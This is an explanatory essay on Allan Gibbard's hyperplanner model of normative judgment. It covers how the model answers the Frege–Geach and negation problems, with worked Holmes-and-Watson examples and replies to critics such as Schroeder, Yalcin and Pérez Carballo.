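# Gibbard's hyperplanner and the expressivist model of normative judgment

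## What is a hyperplanner, and how does it answer the Frege–Geach problem?

A hyperplanner is an imaginary agent who has an opinion on every question of fact and a plan for every situation in which anyone might have to choose. The American philosopher Allan Gibbard introduced the figure in *Thinking How to Live* (2003), a book about what people are doing when they judge that something ought to be done. No human being comes close to being a hyperplanner. Gibbard uses the figure much as a logician uses a complete description of a possible world. Ordinary people's opinions are partial, and it is easier to describe them by saying which complete opinions they leave open.

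The book belongs to the expressivist tradition in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what normative words such as "ought", "wrong" and "permissible" mean. Expressivists explain the meaning of "wrong" by the state of mind that speakers express when they use it, rather than by a fact of wrongness that they describe. In the best-known early version, from the 1930s, A. J. Ayer held that "stealing is wrong" means something like "Boo for stealing!" Someone who boos is voicing her opposition to stealing, not reporting that she opposes it. In an interview with Richard Marshall, Gibbard said that he keeps Ayer's pattern of explanation but not his theory. He added that an expressivist may not identify the state of mind simply as "believing that stealing is wrong", because that would explain nothing.

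### The problem

Expressivism looks most plausible for short sentences that people utter on their own. The trouble starts when those sentences turn up inside longer ones. Woods, in *The Frege-Geach Problem*, gives this argument:

1. Murder is wrong.
2. If murder is wrong, then stealing is permissible.
3. So stealing is permissible.

The conditional is outlandish, but the argument is valid. It uses modus ponens, which infers the "then" part of a conditional from the conditional and its "if" part. But if the meaning of "murder is wrong" is the disapproval a speaker voices with it, the words seem to mean one thing on their own and another after "if". A speaker who asserts the opening premise voices disapproval of murder, while one who asserts only the conditional does not and may have no view about murder at all. The argument would then rest on an ambiguity. Woods compares it to inferring that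 Barclays is the shore of a body of water because Barclays is a bank and banks are the shores of bodies of water.

The Frege–Geach problem starts from Gottlob Frege's distinction between the content of an utterance, which is what a speaker puts forward, and its force, which is her act of putting it forward. Someone who says "if the cat is not on the mat, it is in the garden" has not denied that the cat is on the mat, so the meaning of "not" cannot be an act of denial. In 1960 Peter Geach used the same point against R. M. Hare, who had explained moral language by its use in prescribing and permitting actions.

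Two quick replies to the Frege–Geach problem are inadequate. The first treats moral sentences like commands, which can appear in conditionals such as "if there's beer in the fridge, get me one". But a command can follow only the "then", while a moral sentence can also follow the "if". "If get me a beer, there's beer" is gibberish, whereas "if murder is wrong, it's fun" is strange but intelligible. The second reply is that "murder is wrong" is grammatically a declarative sentence, so we can call it true or false and apply the ordinary rules for "if" and "not". Woods answers with an example adapted from the philosopher Jamie Dreier. The example is a sentence, "Bob is hiyo", that is used only to greet Bob. We can write down the rule that "Bob is hiyo" is true just in case Bob is hiyo and still have no idea what someone would mean by "if Bob is hiyo, then he's in Princeton".

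An expressivist therefore needs an account of content that covers normative sentences both alone and embedded, and that gives them the right logical relations. The account must also cover sentences that mix the normative and the factual, so it cannot use one theory of "if" for moral conditionals and another for factual ones. Woods points out that "if stealing is fun, it's not permitted" looks like a moral claim, while its contrapositive, "if stealing is permitted, it's no fun", looks like a claim about what is fun. The two are equivalent on the usual logic, but a theory that treated them separately would have to say that contraposition had turned a moral claim into a factual one.

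### A stipulated phrase

Gibbard begins with a phrase whose meaning he stipulates, "the thing to do", rather than with "wrong" or "ought". *Modeling with Hyperplans* (Yalcin 2022), a careful reconstruction of the formal model, quotes the stipulation in full. To conclude that fleeing the building is "the thing to do" just is to decide to flee, and to say "fleeing is the thing to do" is to express that decision. Gibbard then asks how a language containing such a phrase would work, whether the supposition is coherent, and what would follow from it. He suspects that important parts of our actual language work this way, but for most of the book he does not argue that they do. He turns to everyday thought only late in the book, to "ask if the shoe fits".

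Gibbard shrewdly starts by stipulating that "the thing to do" doesn't describe a property, so nobody can object that it really does. If the phrase can still be used in conditionals and valid arguments, then language that expresses a state of mind can be part of logically complex sentences. Whether judgments about what one *ought* to do are decisions of this sort is a separate, disputed question.

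Decisions and plans also suit a logic of normative judgment better than Ayer's feelings do, because a logic needs a standard of consistency and plans come with one. In *Is Gibbard a Realist?*, Schroeter and Schroeter (2005) give the example of Joe, who is thinking of courting Cunégonde. There is arguably nothing wrong with his having mixed feelings about courting her. But planning both to court her and not to would be inconsistent, since a plan commits Joe to intending nothing that conflicts with it.

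People also judge what others should do, so Gibbard has to extend the meaning of "plan". I may think that packing is the thing for you to do, but I can't decide for you. Gibbard's answer is that I can decide what to do for the case of being you. Daskal (2009), in *Plan-Based Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes*, explains why "being you" has to include your identity as well as your circumstances. Suppose that Jeremy plans to take a drink if in a certain thirsty man's shoes, and Alice plans not to. If Jeremy meant "if I, Jeremy, were standing there" and Alice meant "if I, Alice, were standing there", each could accept the other's plan without any disagreement. They disagree only if both are planning for the case of being that man, with everything that is true of him.

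### The definitions

Hyperplans grew out of the "complete systems of norms" in Gibbard's *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990). On that book's account, a normative assertion expresses the speaker's acceptance of a system of norms. Gibbard recalls in *Concepts of Concepts as Normative* (2009) that by 2003 he was describing this state of mind as something like having a plan.

The 2003 book gives an exact definition on page 100, which Yalcin reproduces. With the letters slightly changed, it runs as follows.

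An **occasion** is a triple c = ⟨w, i, t⟩ of a possible world w, an agent i in that world, and a time t at which i has a choice to make. Philosophers also call this a centered world, because it marks a position within the world. The position matters because someone could know every impersonal fact about the world and still not know which of its inhabitants she is. Each occasion c has a set of options, O(c), which are the maximally specific acts open to i at t.

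A **hyperplan** h is a function that assigns to every occasion c a non-empty subset h(c) of O(c). On that occasion, h permits the options in h(c) and forbids the rest.

The subset must be non-empty because a plan that forbade every option would leave the agent with nothing to do. It may have more than one member because options can tie. Buridan's ass starves between two equally good bales of hay, but she could permit herself either bale and eat one of them. In his *Reply to Commentators* (2022), Gibbard describes this as the difference between choosing and picking. Planning, in his special sense, settles what to permit, require or forbid oneself. If the plan permits several options, the agent picks one, and that pick is not part of the plan.

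A hyperplan covers every occasion that any agent could face, so it doesn't belong to anyone in particular. An agent can follow a plan only if she can recognise the circumstances it mentions, which is why "buy low, sell high" is useless as a plan for investors. Gibbard therefore adds one restriction, that a hyperplan must permit the same options on any two occasions that the agent cannot tell apart.

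A **fact-plan pair** ⟨c, h⟩ combines an occasion c with a hyperplan h. The occasion settles every question of fact, including who one is and what time it is, and the hyperplan settles every question of what to do. Each pair thus corresponds to the complete state of mind of one possible hyperplanner, which Gibbard calls a hyperstate. In a hyperstate, Morton writes in *Gibbard's Principle of Commitment*, one has "a belief about every question of fact and a plan for every ..."

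Ordinary thinkers are in no such state, and the model represents them by the possibilities they have not ruled out. A **plan-laden state** is the set of fact-plan pairs that a person's beliefs and plans leave open. The set shrinks as the person makes up their mind about the facts or about what to do. This extends the possible-worlds model of belief, which represents Joe's belief that Séraphine has rejected him by the set of possible worlds in which she has. Schroeter and Schroeter explain that one can similarly represent his plan to court Cunégonde by the set of hyperplans that have him court her.

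It is now possible to say when somebody thinks that an act is the thing to do. Let P be Holmes's plan-laden state. Then Holmes thinks that packing is the thing to do just in case

for every pair ⟨c, h⟩ in P, h(c) contains only options in which the agent of c packs.

Both parts of the pair matter here. Yalcin warns against looking at the hyperplans alone and asking whether they all require packing. A hyperplan requires packing on some occasions and forbids it on others, so the verdict depends on which occasion Holmes thinks he is on. When Watson judges what Holmes should do, one must also move the "you are here" marker from Watson to Holmes in each pair that Watson leaves open, and then check what the hyperplan permits there.

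### Watson, Holmes and the train

A very small case shows the whole apparatus in operation. Holmes may have a train to catch. He is looking at a clock, which shows either that there is still time or that there is none, and he can either pack or stay. Watson, in the next room, is wondering what Holmes should do. He can't see the clock. (Holmes can, which is why a plan may treat the two possibilities differently.)

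The example has two occasions, *time* and *no time*, both centered on Holmes. On each occasion, a hyperplan can permit only packing, only staying, or both. That makes 3 × 3 = 9 hyperplans, and pairing each of these with each occasion gives 18 fact-plan pairs. One can think of each pair as a hyperplanner with a definite view about what the clock shows and about what Holmes is to do in either case.

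The content of a sentence is the set of occasion–hyperplan pairs in which it holds. Whether "there is time" holds depends only on the occasion. "Packing is the thing to do" holds exactly when the hyperplan permits only packing on that occasion.

| Sentence | Condition on ⟨c, h⟩ | Pairs with time | Pairs without time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is time | c is *time* | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Packing is the thing to do | h(c) = {pack} | 3 | 3 | 6 |
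| Packing is permissible | h(c) includes packing | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Packing is not the thing to do | h(c) includes staying | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| If there is time, packing is the thing to do | c is *no time*, or h(c) = {pack} | 3 | 9 | 12 |

The logical words are operations on these sets. "Not" takes the complement: "packing is not the thing to do" holds in exactly the 12 pairs where "packing is the thing to do" fails. Those 12 include 6 in which staying is the thing to do and 6 in which either option will do, so the model keeps "packing is not the thing to do" apart from the stronger claim that *not packing* is. (Whether complements explain why a claim conflicts with its negation, or merely record that it does, is a point on which critics have pressed Gibbard hard.) "And" takes the intersection: "there is time and packing is the thing to do" holds in 3 pairs. "If A, then B" holds wherever A fails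 or B holds. An argument is valid when every pair in which all the premises hold is one in which the conclusion holds too. In other words, the intersection of the premises lies inside the conclusion. (Schroeter and Schroeter, describing the same idea for a single premise, print the inclusion the wrong way round, evidently by a slip.)

Before Watson has any opinion, all 18 pairs are open. Suppose he comes to accept that if there is time, packing is the thing to do. This rules out the 6 pairs in which there is time and Holmes may stay, leaving 12. Watson still hasn't decided whether there is time or whether Holmes should pack. He then learns that there is time, which rules out every remaining *no time* pair and leaves 3. Packing is the thing to do in all 3, so modus ponens is valid, and Watson can conclude that Holmes should pack without settling anything else. The 3 pairs differ only in what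 they permit Holmes to do if there is no time, and Watson can remain undecided about that.

The same reasoning works for any two sets of pairs, such as A for "murder is wrong" and B for "stealing is permissible". The conditional "if murder is wrong, stealing is permissible" holds in the pairs that lie outside A or inside B. Intersecting those pairs with A leaves the overlap of A and B, which lies inside B. An expressivist still has to say which plans "wrong" is about (in Woods's gloss on Gibbard, plans to blame people for doing the thing), but the validity of Woods's argument does not depend on the answer.

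Gibbard's account avoids the ambiguity that Geach complained of, because "packing is the thing to do" contributes the same 6 pairs whether Watson asserts it or merely supposes it after an "if". Only his use of the set changes. Asserting the simple sentence expresses a state that rules out every pair outside the 6. Asserting the conditional expresses a state that rules out the 6 pairs in which there is time and staying is allowed. This is a legitimate state of mind, though it is neither a decision to pack nor a belief about whether there is time. Gibbard keeps Frege's separation of force from content. He also keeps the expressivist order of explanation, since the pairs are possible states of mind, those of hyperplanners.

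The model's treatment of "if" is somewhat doubtful, because it uses the logician's material conditional, which holds whenever its "if" part fails. The English word is more demanding. Once Watson becomes certain that there is no time, the model has him automatically accepting both "if there is time, packing is the thing to do" and "if there is time, staying is the thing to do". Gibbard does not think that ordinary conditionals work like this. In his reply he repeats a view he has held for decades, that "if the keys are on the shelf, they'll get lost" expresses high confidence that the keys will get lost, given that they are on the shelf. But the difficulty arises for conditionals about keys as well as for those about what Holmes ought to do, so it is not an objection to expressivism in particular.

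### One kind of content

Yalcin asks why the model pairs occasions with hyperplans, rather than giving Watson a set of occasions for his beliefs and a separate set of hyperplans for his views about what to do. Gibbard concedes in his reply that two sets would be enough for Holmes's own judgment about himself, but says they would not be enough for an observer such as Watson. The small model supports this claim. Suppose that Holmes's brother Mycroft, whom Watson trusts completely, tells Watson only that packing is the thing for Holmes to do, and nothing about the clock. Watson is left with 6 pairs, which include both occasions and 5 of the 9 hyperplans. If we split these pairs into a list of 2 occasions and a list of 5 hyperplans, then combine the lists freely, we get 10 pairs, and in 4 of these Holmes may stay. The separate lists therefore lose the information that packing is the thing for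 Holmes to do, which is what Watson learned from Mycroft.

This account needs almost no additions to handle mixed sentences. "There is time" is a set of pairs, and so is "packing is the thing to do". The operations for "not", "and" and "if" work the same way whether the facts, the plans or both determine a set's members. The contrapositive that caused trouble earlier is also harmless, because "if packing is not the thing to do, there is no time" holds in the same 12 pairs as the original conditional, even if one sounds more like a claim about trains than the other.

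The model does not require normative facts. Its occasions contain clocks, trains, people and acts, but no additional property of to-be-doneness. As Yalcin points out, there is a fact about which occasion Holmes is actually on, and his beliefs are in good order when they do not rule it out, but there is no "actual hyperplan" that his plans could match or miss in the same way. Gibbard is still content to call normative claims true. He told Marshall that "torture for fun is wrong" is as true as anything could be, meaning only that torture for fun is wrong. By the same reasoning, someone who calls one of the nine hyperplans the right one is taking a stand on when to pack.

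## Does the model explain why a normative claim conflicts with its negation?

Because "not" takes the complement of a set of fact-plan pairs, "packing is the thing to do" and "packing is not the thing to do" never both hold at the same pair. That is the right result, but an expressivist also faces the negation problem, which is to explain which state of mind the negated sentence expresses and why something is wrong with being in both states at once.

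### Three places for "not"

Unwin (2001), in *Norms and Negation*, raised the problem against the logic of Gibbard's earlier book. Schroeder (2008), in *How Expressivists Can and Should Solve Their Problem with Negation*, explains it using a sentence about a man called Jon. If thinking something wrong is just disapproving of it, as a simple expressivist might suppose, then the two columns below should match.

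| What Jon thinks | Jon's attitude |
|---|---|
| Jon thinks that murdering is wrong | Jon disapproves of murdering |
| Jon does **not** think that murdering is wrong | Jon does **not** disapprove of murdering |
| Jon thinks that murdering is **not** wrong | ? |
| Jon thinks that **not** murdering is wrong | Jon disapproves of **not** murdering |

If Jon merely doesn't think that murdering is wrong, he may never have considered the matter. If he thinks that murdering is not wrong, he thinks it permissible. If he thinks that *not* murdering is wrong, he thinks it obligatory. We can insert "not" before "wrong" in "thinks that murdering is wrong", but "disapproves of murdering" has no corresponding place for it, because the single verb "disapproves" covers both the thinking and the wrongness.

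Schroeder proves that Jon couldn't be disapproving of something else in the row with the question mark, using stealing as the example. Let "stealing is not wrong" express disapproval of some x, and let "not stealing is not wrong" express disapproval of some y. If x is to explain the conflict with "stealing is wrong", then x must be incompatible with stealing. By the same reasoning, y must be incompatible with not stealing. But then nobody can do both x and y, so disapproving of x should conflict with disapproving of y, and the two sentences should conflict as well. They don't conflict, because someone can consistently think that neither an act nor its omission is wrong, as most of us do about whistling.

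So the expressivist needs another attitude for that row, usually called "tolerance". Schroeder objects that naming the attitude explains nothing. He imagines a speaker who believes in two unanalysable properties, permissibility and impermissibility. She says that "not permissible" is just her way of saying "impermissible", and adds that nothing can have both. We would want to know why nothing can. An expressivist who says that nobody can coherently disapprove of murder and tolerate it must likewise explain why.

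### Are hyperplanners ever neutral?

Schroeder has two objections to Gibbard's treatment of negation. The formal one is that Gibbard can't distinguish the last two rows of the table. On Schroeder's reading, a hyperplanner has always decided either to do a thing or not to do it, and is never neutral, so every hyperplanner who thinks that murdering is not wrong also thinks that not murdering is wrong.

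The Holmes example provides a test. For simplicity, "wrong" here means "ruled out by the plan", and the only hyperplans allowed are strategies, which permit exactly one option on every occasion. Two options and two occasions give 4 strategies, and pairing each strategy with each occasion gives 8 fact-plan pairs. The table compares these 8 pairs with the original 18.

| Sentence | Strategies only (8 pairs) | All hyperplans (18 pairs) |
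|---|---|---|
| Packing is wrong | 4 | 6 |
| Packing is not wrong | 4 | 12 |
| Not packing is wrong | the same 4 | 6 of those 12 |

If hyperplans can only be strategies, Schroeder is right, since Watson can't think that Holmes may pack without thinking that he must. If hyperplans can also permit both options, the two claims differ in the 6 pairs where Holmes may do either, because there he may pack but doesn't have to.

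In *Why the Negation Problem Is Not a Problem for Expressivism*, Schwartz and Hom (2014) describe a person whom the strategies-only model would suit, a hard-core utilitarian who thinks that an act is required if it maximises welfare and forbidden if it doesn't. For her, "not required" amounts to "forbidden". They attribute the negation problem to a quantifier hidden in words like "required" and "permitted", much as "Sally loves tennis" may mean that she likes *everything* about it. Hyperplans have roughly this kind of quantifier built in. Packing is the thing to do when *all* the options that the plan permits involve packing, and it is permissible when *some* of them do. A strategy permits only one option, so "all" and "some" are equivalent.

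Gibbard's definition of a hyperplan already allows ties. He confirms this in a passage about Buridan's ass, quoted by Yalcin, where he says that a wise ass choosing one bale "wouldn't thereby rule out choosing either". The word "strategy", for a plan without ties, comes from a later article of Gibbard's. The formal objection therefore works against strategies, but not against hyperplans as Gibbard defines them.

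In *Negation for expressivists*, Schroeder discusses a repair that allows ties, which he credits to Dreier (2006). Dreier proposes that hyperplanners can be indifferent but not undecided. An indifferent person has decided that it doesn't matter which option she takes, whereas an undecided person hasn't made up her mind. The model can represent both. If Watson is certain that there is time and thinks that Holmes may either pack or stay, every pair Watson leaves open permits both. If Watson is undecided, he might leave open some pairs that permit only packing and others that permit only staying.

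The model can now fill every row of Jon's table. To think that packing is wrong is to leave open only pairs that forbid it. A "not" can apply to this whole condition, so that *not all* the open pairs forbid packing. It can apply to the forbidding, so that each open pair does *not* forbid packing. Or it can apply to the act, so that each open pair forbids *not* packing.

Schroeder adds in a note that Gibbard can't accept Dreier's help. He thinks Gibbard's argument that normative terms pick out natural properties needs hyperplanners who are never indifferent, but he doesn't say why. A hyperplan with ties still sorts every option on every occasion into the permitted and the forbidden, which seems enough to fix a natural property shared by all the permitted ones. Dreier's own worry, which Schroeder reports, seems more serious. An expressivist may have to explain the difference between indifference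 and indecision rather than assume it. The sets of pairs represent this difference but don't explain what it consists in.

### Why should the two states conflict?

Schroeder says his explanatory objection would stand even if Gibbard's account worked formally. The model uses a set of hyperplanners to represent the state of thinking that murdering is wrong. That state is whichever one disagrees with every hyperplanner outside the set. The set's complement represents thinking that murdering is not wrong, which is whichever state disagrees with every hyperplanner inside the set. So the two states conflict, but only because Gibbard has described the second as one that conflicts with the first. We can't learn from this description what the second state is like, or even whether it exists.

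Attitudes can be inconsistent in two ways. **A-type inconsistency** holds between instances of the same attitude with incompatible contents, such as believing that grass is green and believing that it isn't. Intentions work the same way, but wondering does not, since one can wonder whether it will rain and also wonder whether it won't without being inconsistent. Schroeder calls attitudes like belief and intention "inconsistency-transmitting". **B-type inconsistency** holds between different attitudes to the same content, such as disapproving of murder and tolerating it. Schroeder thinks expressivists may rely on A-type inconsistency, because belief and intention are familiar examples of it, but must explain any B-type inconsistency they need.

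Allowing ties makes this conflict harder for Gibbard to explain. If one strategist plans to pack and another plans to stay, their conflict is easy to understand, because nobody can carry out both plans. But if "packing is wrong" is to conflict with "packing is not wrong", a hyperplanner who forbids herself to pack must also disagree with one who permits herself either option. The indifferent one may happen to stay too, so the incompatibility of packing and staying can't explain their disagreement. They disagree because one forbids packing and the other permits it, which is a B-type inconsistency.

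Expressivists also have more than one such conflict to explain. "Murdering is wrong and stealing is wrong" doesn't express disapproval of a single act, so Schroeder argues that it must express a further attitude, and its negation yet another. Longer sentences will need still more attitudes. He thinks that existing expressivist theories end up with an infinite list of attitudes and an unexplained conflict between every sentence and its negation.

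### Being for

Schroeder's own solution is to split disapproval into two parts, a general attitude that he calls "being for" and something that one is for. To disapprove of murdering is to be for blaming people for it. The missing "not" now has somewhere to go:

- Jon is **not** for blaming for murdering (he doesn't think that it is wrong).
- Jon is for **not** blaming for murdering (he thinks that it is not wrong).
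- Jon is for blaming for **not** murdering (he thinks that not murdering is wrong).

Tolerance is thus being for not blaming. It conflicts with disapproval because blaming and not blaming are incompatible, so what looked like a B-type inconsistency is an A-type one. More generally, if a purely normative sentence expresses being for something, its negation expresses being for the opposite, and similar rules cover "and" and "or". Schroeder then derives the validity of Geach's moral modus ponens from the single assumption that being for is inconsistency-transmitting. This is a real explanation, and it identifies the state of mind each sentence expresses.

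Mixed sentences complicate this explanation. "Murdering is wrong and grass is green" conflicts with both "murdering is not wrong" and "grass is not green". If some of these sentences express belief and others express being for, the A-type explanation no longer covers them all. Schroeder concludes that belief itself must be a kind of being for. This is a startling conclusion for an expressivist, since many expressivists start from a sharp contrast between belief and motivation.

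Incurvati and Schlöder, in *Inferential Expressivism and the Negation Problem*, follow the consequences through Schroeder's book *Being For* (2008). There, to believe that grass is green is to be for proceeding as if grass is green. This leaves one place too many for "not", because being for *not proceeding* as if grass is green differs from being for proceeding as if grass is *not green*. Schroeder therefore has each sentence express a pair of attitudes, one at least as strong as the other. For normative sentences the two have to be identical, or the original problem returns. He also suggests that "might" replaces the stronger attitude with the weaker. Since the two are identical for "murdering is wrong", that sentence would mean the same as "murdering might be wrong". Schroeder acknowledges that something here needs revision. He isn't an expressivist, and he regards the difficulties as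 evidence against expressivism.

Gibbard's model has no such trouble with mixed sentences, because a single pair settles both the facts and the plans. But it does share another problem. Faraci (2017), in *On Leaving Room for Doubt*, argues that popular solutions to the negation problem make it incoherent to doubt whether there is any truth about what to do. If "murdering is not wrong" expresses being for not blaming murderers, then someone who says it takes a stand on what to do, just as someone who says "murdering is wrong" does, and anyone who suspects that all such stands are mistaken has no way to say so. In Gibbard's model every hyperplan must permit something on every occasion, so "Holmes may pack or he may stay" holds in all 18 pairs. A hyperplanner therefore can't think that the question of what to do has no answer, although she can think that everything is permissible. Some expressivists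 would welcome this result, since R. M. Hare argued that the worry that "nothing matters" is confused.

### Taking disagreement as basic

Gibbard replies to the explanatory objection by saying that explanation has to stop somewhere. On the orthodox view, to disagree with a claim is to accept its negation. Gibbard reverses this and explains accepting the negation as disagreeing with the claim. He has no deeper account of disagreement and admits that this may look like theft, but in a passage that Yalcin quotes, he writes, "It's a thieving world, and I'm no worse than the others." He points out that his opponents start from an unexplained notion of truth.

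Taking disagreement as basic does help with Unwin's puzzle about an earlier formulation. On that formulation, to think that cannibalism is not wrong is to "rule out" thinking that it is wrong, but a committed agnostic also rules this out, since she has resolved to have no opinion. In 2003 Gibbard could answer that the agnostic doesn't *disagree* with people who think cannibalism wrong. But this answer doesn't supply the explanation that Schroeder asked for, and at best shows that other people lack one too.

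Gibbard goes a little further in his reply to Yalcin, where he explains permitting, requiring and forbidding by their role in how an agent comes to act. She sorts her options into those she permits, requires or forbids, and then does one that she permits. This at least identifies the state that Schroeder found missing in simple cases. It also suggests that permitting conflicts with forbidding because someone who permits and forbids the same option hasn't finished sorting her options. Gibbard doesn't draw this conclusion, and the explanation would need more work to cover the states that complex sentences express.

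Pérez Carballo's *Negation, expressivism, and intentionality* argues that descriptivists, who think that moral claims describe the world, have no better explanation. They say that "cannibalism is wrong" and its negation have incompatible contents, and that it is inconsistent to believe incompatible contents. An expressivist can say that the two sentences correspond to sets of norms with no member in common, and that it is inconsistent to accept two such sets. This explanation is A-type in form, because acceptance is one attitude with incompatible objects. Each side relies on a principle of coherence, and the descriptivist's is better only if beliefs conflict *because* their contents do.

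Pérez Carballo doubts that the incompatible contents we assign to two beliefs explain why the beliefs conflict. If it is 20 degrees in Boston and 85 in Canberra, the fact that 20 is less than 85 doesn't explain why Boston is colder. We give Boston the lower number partly because it is colder. Similarly, we may assign incompatible contents to two beliefs partly because the beliefs already conflict.

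His other example is Lars, who wrongly believes that cats and dogs always go around together. Whenever Lars comes to believe that there is a dog in the house, or that there is a cat, he goes into a certain belief state. Intuitively, this is the belief that there is a dog *and* a cat. But the state reliably accompanies the presence of a dog *or* a cat, so a theory that determines a belief's content from its usual causes will get the wrong answer. One remedy is to notice that the state conflicts with believing that there are no cats in the house, as only the "and" content does. But this remedy uses the conflict to determine the content, so the content can't explain the conflict.

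The argument assumes that we can explain in non-mental terms why thoughts have the contents they do, and Pérez Carballo concedes that there might be another way to deal with Lars. He also concludes only that if expressivists have no adequate explanation of negation, neither does anyone else. That is an effective answer to the claim that expressivists have a *special* problem. It is stronger than Gibbard's answer, which was only that the two orders of explanation were on a par, but it doesn't show that either explanation is good.

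Pérez Carballo works with the norms of Gibbard's 1990 book, which sort acts into the required, the forbidden and the merely permitted. He warns that his argument may not fit the hyperplans of 2003, which sort options into only two categories. But the three categories seem easy to recover from a hyperplan. An act is required if all the permitted options involve it, forbidden if none do, and merely permitted if only some do. He also suggests what the mental states might be like. Someone who thinks cannibalism wrong is disposed to feel guilt if she engages in it and resentment if others do. Someone who thinks it not wrong is disposed *not* to feel these things, and an agnostic has neither disposition.

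### Two ways of changing the foundations

Incurvati and Schlöder accept that some B-type inconsistency is basic, but they want as little of it as possible. They start from assent and dissent, which people express when they answer their own questions with "Yes!" or "No!". It is inconsistent to assent to and dissent from the same claim. Anyone who assents to "grass is not green" is committed to dissenting from "grass is green", and this commitment is part of what "not" means. Schroeder also has to leave unexplained why belief transmits inconsistency when wondering doesn't. And B-type inconsistency isn't as unusual as he suggests, since believing that it will rain seems to conflict with wondering whether it will.

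On their account, "wrong" is an ordinary predicate with a special rule of inference that lets one infer disapproval of murdering from assent to "murdering is wrong", and vice versa. "Murdering is not wrong" therefore expresses assent to a negated claim, so they don't need a separate attitude of tolerance. The dissent involved must be firm. Someone who answers "No!" to "Will X or Y win the election?" only because Z might win can come to agree, without changing her mind, if Z drops out. Someone who says that murdering is not wrong, however, dissents even from the claim that it *might* be wrong. This distinguishes "not wrong" from "might not be wrong". The account also distinguishes "is wrong" from "might be wrong", which Schroeder's theory conflated.

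This seems to me the simplest answer to the explanatory objection, since it needs only a few basic attitudes to explain sentences of any length. But it is an alternative to Gibbard's model, not a defence of it, because rules of inference give the meaning of "wrong" and hyperplanners play no part in the explanation.

Yalcin keeps Gibbard's hyperplans but interprets them differently. For Gibbard, the possibilities in the model are the states of mind of fully decided thinkers. Yalcin prefers what he calls the orthodox reading, on which an occasion is a way things might be for someone and a hyperplan is just a function. The content of an ordinary state of mind is then a set of pairs, each consisting of an occasion and a hyperplan. He thinks the view is still expressivist, because it starts with what it is to *think* that Holmes ought to pack and explains this without mentioning any normative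 fact.

On this reading, Watson's thinking that packing is wrong and his thinking that it isn't have contents with no pair in common, which is why the two conflict. We no longer have to take disagreement between states of mind as basic. But the explanation is incomplete. When two factual beliefs have no possibility in common, at least one of them must be false. No hyperplan is the actual one, so falsehood can't be what is wrong with accepting two incompatible sets of plans. Yalcin would have to appeal to how normative judgments guide action, and he mentions such an account of their functional role only as something one might give. He claims only that his view leaves no more unexplained than Gibbard's does.

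Gibbard thinks the difference matters less, and in his reply he says that he moves freely between ruling out a way things may be and ruling out the belief that they are that way. He concedes that contents are the more natural starting point for a sentence like "although I don't believe that grass is green, it is", an example from Robert Stalnaker. That sentence describes something possible, but no hyperplanner who knew her own mind could accept it. He doesn't make the same concession for normative claims, where he says no genuine relation between a thought and the state of affairs it is about could explain what is going on.

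## Is judging that one ought to act the same as planning to act?

Gibbard's model shows how judgments with the structure of plans could stand in logical relations, but it doesn't follow that our judgments about what we ought to do *are* plans. Gibbard makes a strong form of this further claim in *Thinking How to Live*. In a passage that Yalcin quotes, he says that if I fail to defy a bully when I could, I don't really believe that I ought to defy him. A critic could deny that normative judgments are plans and still use hyperplans to model them, whatever sort of state they turn out to be. But a few objections apply to the model too.

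### Weakness of will

People often seem to believe that they ought to do something and then not do it. The moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who rejects Gibbard's claim, describes a patient who is convinced that he must call his doctor to find out whether he has cancer. He dreads the answer, and although he keeps thinking "I must call", he doesn't call.

In 2003 Gibbard answered such cases by saying that the mind is divided. The part of the patient that keeps him from phoning never accepted the plan to call, so that part doesn't think he ought to. Yalcin compares this to a familiar problem with possible-worlds models of belief, which imply that people believe every consequence of what they believe. One remedy is to represent a person's beliefs by several sets of worlds instead of one. Similarly, we could give the patient two sets of fact-plan pairs, one that requires calling and one that doesn't.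 The model can therefore represent weakness of will. But it is harder to use a divided mind to defend the claim that real judgments about what one ought to do are plans to do it, because the only evidence of the dissenting part is the patient's failure to call, which is what Gibbard has to explain.

Gibbard returns to the patient in his *Reply to Commentators* and suggests other descriptions. The patient may really be thinking "I must call, but not quite yet", or he may shrink back at the last moment and so change his mind. His thoughts may also be too unsettled for any exact description to be right. Gibbard then mentions a different view, on which someone can believe he must call right now and still not call, but is inconsistent if he does this. Gibbard says he has lately "retreated to this view", though he isn't sure he needs to.

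This retreat concedes a lot, because if the patient can believe that he must call without calling, his belief isn't a decision to call in the ordinary sense. It only commits him to calling, much as accepting an argument's premises commits him to its conclusion. Gibbard still insists that anyone who doesn't see what he must do as bearing on what to do misses the point of the word "must".

He also narrows the claim to the "ought" that settles what to do, which he treats as equivalent to "must". We sometimes use "ought" in a weaker sense. Jean-Paul Sartre described a young man in occupied France who could either look after his mother or join the Resistance. We might say that the man ought to do each, meaning only that there is a weighty consideration in favour of each. Setting this weaker sense aside removes some apparent counterexamples, but not Scanlon's, since the patient thinks that he *must*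 call.

In *Deciding for Others*, Ayars (2022) defends a version of plan expressivism that allows for wholehearted weakness of will. She identifies normative judgments with decisions, but by "decision" she means a state that ends deliberation and comes just before an intention. She compares this to a car journey in which a passenger reads the map and a driver steers. The passenger's instructions, such as "turn left here" or "either way would be okay", settle the route. The driver follows them when all goes well, but he can ignore them. Someone who gets drunk at a party while knowing that she shouldn't is like a car whose driver has stopped listening. This seems to explain the patient better than a divided mind does. The drawback is that "decision" becomes a technical term for a state we know mainly by what it does.

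### Choosing and picking

The opposite problem is planning to do something without thinking that one ought to do it. Yalcin decides to walk to his couch and to start with his left foot. He doesn't think that he *ought* to start with the left, because the right would do just as well.

Hyperplans allow for ties, but Yalcin regards both feet as permissible and has also decided on the left. The fact-plan pairs that represent his judgment must permit both feet, while those that represent his decision must permit only the left, so one set of pairs can't represent both the judgment and the decision. Ayars reports that the philosopher Michael Bratman calls this the "restriction problem". Gibbard starts with decisions in general and needs a way to say which of them the word "ought" can express.

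Yalcin suspects that the phrase "thinking what to do" makes it easy to miss the gap between judging that one ought to act and planning to act. The phrase can mean deciding which act to perform, or it can mean thinking what is *to be done*, as when one tells a housekeeper that the house is to be cleaned. Explaining "ought" in terms of deciding would tell us something new, whereas explaining it in terms of what is to be done would just use another phrase for "ought".

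In 2003 Gibbard distinguished rejecting an option because one prefers another from merely not taking it because one is indifferent. Yalcin is surprised that Gibbard appeals to preference, since planning was supposed to be a state of its own. The distinction also doesn't close the gap between judging that one ought to act and planning to act. Someone who is indifferent and steps left has still decided on something more specific than anything he thought he ought to do.

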